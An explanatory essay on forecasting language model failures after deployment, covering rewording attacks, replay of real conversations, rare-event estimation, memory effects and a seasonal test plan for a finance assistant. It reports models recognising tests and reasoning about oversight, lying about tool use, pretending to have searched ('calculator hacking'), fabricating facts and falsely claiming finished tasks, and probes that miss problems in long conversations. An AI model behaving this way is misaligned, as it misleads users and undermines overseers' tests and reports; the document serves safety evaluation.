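Users write part of a language model's input, so the model can encounter conditions that no tester listed. Its behaviour can change, and change back, while its weights stay the same, because its output also depends on the user's message and the material the system supplies, such as standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, saved notes about the user and results from tools. If that supplied material returns to an earlier state, the model's earlier behaviour may return too.

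A household finance assistant might get questions about budgets for most of the year and about tax returns in spring. It keeps notes about each user from one year to the next.

### How fixed weights can return to an old regime

People who return with the same question will rarely phrase it the same way, and wording alone can have a large effect on a model's answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without adding any tricks. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. That is the most extreme of the 25 results, so typical shifts are smaller.

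The software around a model can also affect test results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared GPT-5.4's live responses with responses the same model gave in a test environment, starting from conversations of the same period. Some failures occurred at very different rates in the two settings, although the weights were identical. The researchers suspect that their test software processed requests differently from the live system.

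A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and about 99 to 100% of the cases from traditional evaluations. The model reasoned about its oversight in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for cheating on tasks. Such tests may therefore measure behaviour under conditions that rarely occur in real use.

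The evidence on whether failures vary by date is weaker. Williams and colleagues found that the median category of failure varied more between weeks of a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. But OpenAI also updated the standing instructions during those weeks, so the variation could come from the users, the instructions or both.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models perform poorly on long inputs and conversations with many turns. Its own probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, also perform poorly on them. A safety monitor that works early in a conversation may therefore miss a problem later on.

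The argument about saved memory and routers is conjecture based on how such systems work. An assistant might note one April that a user wants forms submitted without a final check. The next April, a search for "tax return" could bring that note back into the prompt, even if the user now has a business and far more complicated taxes. A router, which chooses a model version for each message, could send tax questions to an older version that handles few other requests. Users would then encounter that version's faults again every spring.

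Testers should rule out chance before calling a difference in a model's answers a change of regime. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A single bad answer in April may therefore occur even if the failure rate has not changed since November.

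### Three conditions for drawing conclusions from a test

According to Kaur, inferring behaviour in use from a test requires statistical sufficiency, distributional validity and structural generalization. The first can be calculated. The table shows how many independent prompts a model must pass, with no failures, to support each conclusion. The odds compare a model that fails at the rate in the column heading with one that fails half as often.

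| Conclusion | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The last row suits a developer who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, which is enough to support the first three conclusions at a failure rate of 1% but none at 0.1%. With zero failures in 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%. Kaur recommends that developers publish this bound instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful output.

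Comparing two versions takes many more cases. A team needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, the chance of detecting it is 23%. A team could have good evidence that this year's assistant fails less than 1% of the time and still not know whether it is safer than last year's.

The team also has to state what it counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, for which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found harmful responses to 4 of the prompts. Readers can't use those figures to calculate the failure rate per response, which is what users would experience.

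A larger sample can't make up for inputs from the wrong conditions. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The prompts within those sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries covered only ordinary use, so the sets may still resemble what attackers send.

Structural generalization means that the model avoids the harm itself, whatever the phrasing. Angell and colleagues' rewordings suggest that current models often fail to do this.

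### Replaying old conversations to a new model

One way to obtain realistic inputs is to reuse real ones. Williams and colleagues extended OpenAI's earlier work on production evaluations, published in December 2025, into a five-step procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
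3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Use an automated grader to measure how often each known kind occurs, and record these rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grader to live conversations and compare.

They tried this on GPT-5 and three successors, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The table shows GPT-5.4's rates for some of the 20 categories they tracked, in cases per 100,000 responses. Calculator hacking means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

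| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it predicted that calculator hacking would fall when it rose, and its estimate was a twentieth of the true rate. Across all 20 categories, the replay was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. But among the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was closer than that assumption in eight.

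Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.4 system card that error rates on those prompts do not represent average traffic. When the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts did so in 7. This is good evidence for using replay to predict which failures will become more common. However, most of the evidence comes from earlier releases, studied in retrospect. The researchers also made the GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table after the model's release, though they finalized them before looking at the outcomes.

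### When last month's conversations omit next month's condition

Suppose the finance assistant fails in 20 of every 100,000 budget conversations and 200 of every 100,000 tax conversations. A team replays November's traffic, which contains no tax questions, and forecasts 20 failures per 100,000 conversations. In spring, when 40% of conversations are about tax, the rate is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 200 = 92 per 100,000, or 4.6 times the forecast.

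Williams and colleagues list seasonal variation as a limitation of their method. They sampled over a long period partly to be robust to it, but concluded that the most recent traffic might have predicted better. Their data can't show which choice is better when conditions return, because the samples run from August 2025 to March 2026 and no month appears in two different years. The data do show that a short gap between sampling and testing can be harmless. The GPT-5.4 forecast used conversations from December and January and was tested in mid to late March. If the test environment had matched the live one, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

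To prepare for a season that returns after a year, developers can keep last year's conversations, just as other systems keep old models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) provides some evidence that old conversations stay useful. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to five recent OpenAI models. The failure rates they predicted this way were typically within a factor of three of the real ones, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. The old conversations also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although no model did this when the conversations were written.

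The errors were far larger for failures linked to agent-like work, such as false claims of having finished a task. WildChat contains mostly short chats without tools. An archive of last spring's tax conversations would probably be a better guide to the assistant's answers than to its handling of a new tool for filing returns.

Replay has another weakness when the assistant has memory. It regenerates only one response, so it can't show what the new model would write in its notes or how those notes would affect the user a year later. Williams and colleagues report no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting failure rates within ordinary chats.

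### Forecasting the worst case from a small test

When failures are common enough to count, a team can forecast their number by multiplying the failure probability per response by the expected number of queries, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does. Its probabilities come from 90 prompts and 9,000 responses per model, so the forecast is only as representative as those 90 prompts.

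Some failures are too rare to appear in any affordable test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate them by measuring how close each test query comes to causing one. They calculate p, the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p).

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst query in a much larger set. In this invented example, that score rises by 0.3 each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

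| Queries | Score of the worst query | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | −0.9 | 8.5% |
| 100,000 | −0.6 | 16% |

A team that tested 1,000 queries could measure the first two rows and forecast the others. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts in experiments, many of which concerned instructions for making dangerous substances. Their forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The largest deployment they simulated in these tests had 90,000 queries, far fewer than a popular assistant receives in a day.

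The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that collecting queries in a beta test helps meet this assumption but doesn't handle changes over time. In the finance example, a line fitted to November's queries describes budget questions, so it contains no information about tax questions if those have their own, higher scores.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can fail even without a change of season. If one query in 10,000 is dangerous, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none, while a million later queries will include about 100. They prove that missing these queries makes the forecast too low. Using real prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was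 too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

One solution is to train the model so that its scores on common queries predict its scores on rare ones. This cut the squared forecasting error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks, and by a median factor of 3.3 on the toxic prompts for one small model. The training still needs examples of rare queries, so a team can't use it for a season it has no data from.

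Angell and colleagues measure p, and so make the forecast, with a tenth to a twentieth of the usual number of samples. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, count those answers, and correct mathematically for the alteration. They also report accurate forecasts for "unseen queries". For this test, they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it. Nearly every question must have had rewordings in both parts, which made the test easy, so the result is little evidence that forecasts would be accurate for questions on a new subject.

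Estimates that take less compute can also be dangerously wrong. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that some methods return zero for the rarest events. When an underestimate would be much worse than an overestimate, they favour methods that tend to overestimate.

### Whether a failure returns when access does

After an incident, a developer may withdraw an agent's tools or require a person to approve its actions. Lifting these restrictions brings back the earlier conditions, and an incident report should help outsiders judge whether the failure came back too. A lack of incidents while the tools are withdrawn doesn't show that the failure is fixed, since an agent without tools can't misuse them. A period without incidents after the tools are restored can also mislead. Suppose an agent caused harm in one task out of 2,000 before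 the pause. If the developer had fixed nothing, the agent would still have a 61% chance of completing its first 1,000 tasks afterwards without harm. The chance of a harmless run falls below 5% only after about 6,000 tasks.

A useful report states how many tasks the agent carried out before and after the pause, and whether they were of the same kind. It also covers what changed in between and whether the developer checked for the failure in the same way both times. If the agent got its tools back only for easy tasks, a lack of failures since then doesn't show that the fix works on hard ones.

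Failures can fade and return without any pause. Williams and colleagues found hateful content in 11.4 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. Someone who compared only GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 might have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Changes in the models, their users or both could explain these differences. But the replay, which gave GPT-5.4 the conversations of GPT-5.2's users, also forecast a rise, so the model probably accounts for part of the increase between those two versions.

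A developer can rehearse the return of tool access without changing live systems. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tool replies in coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool replies, and read-only access to network services. A second model then tried to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all four; guessing would give 50%. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this second model, so a different model might be better at spotting the simulation. A team planning to restore access after a pause should include the tasks that led to the pause in its rehearsal.

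### A test plan for the finance assistant

The plan below uses invented numbers and assumes that users have agreed to the reuse of their conversations.

**Traffic samples.** The team keeps 20,000 conversations from last spring's tax season and takes 100,000 from recent ordinary months, with at most one per user, because similar cases shrink the effective sample size. At the failure rates given earlier, it can expect about 40 failures in the first set and 20 in the second. The 95% margins are roughly 31% of the first rate and 44% of the second. If tax questions make up 30% to 50% of spring traffic, the forecast is 74 to 110 failures per 100,000 conversations.

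Graders must use this year's tax rules, because the correct answers may have changed since last spring. The team also adds reworded old questions, along with new questions about rules that didn't exist last year. For the rarest failures, it fits a separate line to each season's scores and plans for the worse forecast.

**Repeated visits.** The team creates 600 test accounts and takes each through budget questions and then tax questions, twice. It keeps the memory switched on throughout and sets the system's clock to match each season. Before the second tax season, it copies every account and empties the memory of one copy. Both copies then get the same questions.

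If 2.5% of accounts fail only with their memory and 0.5% fail only without it, a test on about 580 accounts has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the copies with memory do worse, the team can delete one season's notes at a time to find which cause the failures. The team also asks some questions both in a new conversation and after 50 turns, to separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of saved notes.

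**Version changes.** A new version will have to read notes that the old one wrote, so the team tests it once with those notes and once with its own. It compares both results with the old version's on the same accounts. The team also counts new failures separately from the total and reruns old jailbreaks. If a router chooses among versions, the team has every version answer the full set of questions, even those versions that normally get few of them.

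**Triggers for a new test.** The team fixes these before release:

| Trigger | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Six weeks before each tax season | Last spring's conversations, with this year's rules |
| Tax questions leave the range of 30 to 50% of spring traffic | The forecast, with new shares; new samples if the questions have changed too |
| A change to the model, instructions, tools or router | The replay and the comparison of versions |
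| A change in how the system saves or searches its notes | The repeated visits |
| Restored tool access after a pause | The tasks that led to the pause, first with simulated tools |
| 20 or more failures in the first 5,000 tax conversations | Everything for that season, with human approval for filings until it is done |

For the last trigger, the forecast implies about ten failures. If the forecast is right and the conversations are independent, the chance of 20 or more failures is below 0.5%. The team should grade those 5,000 conversations within days, because the tax season may end before a monthly report comes out. The team should then archive a sample for next spring, together with the version of the assistant, its instructions and the tax rules that applied.
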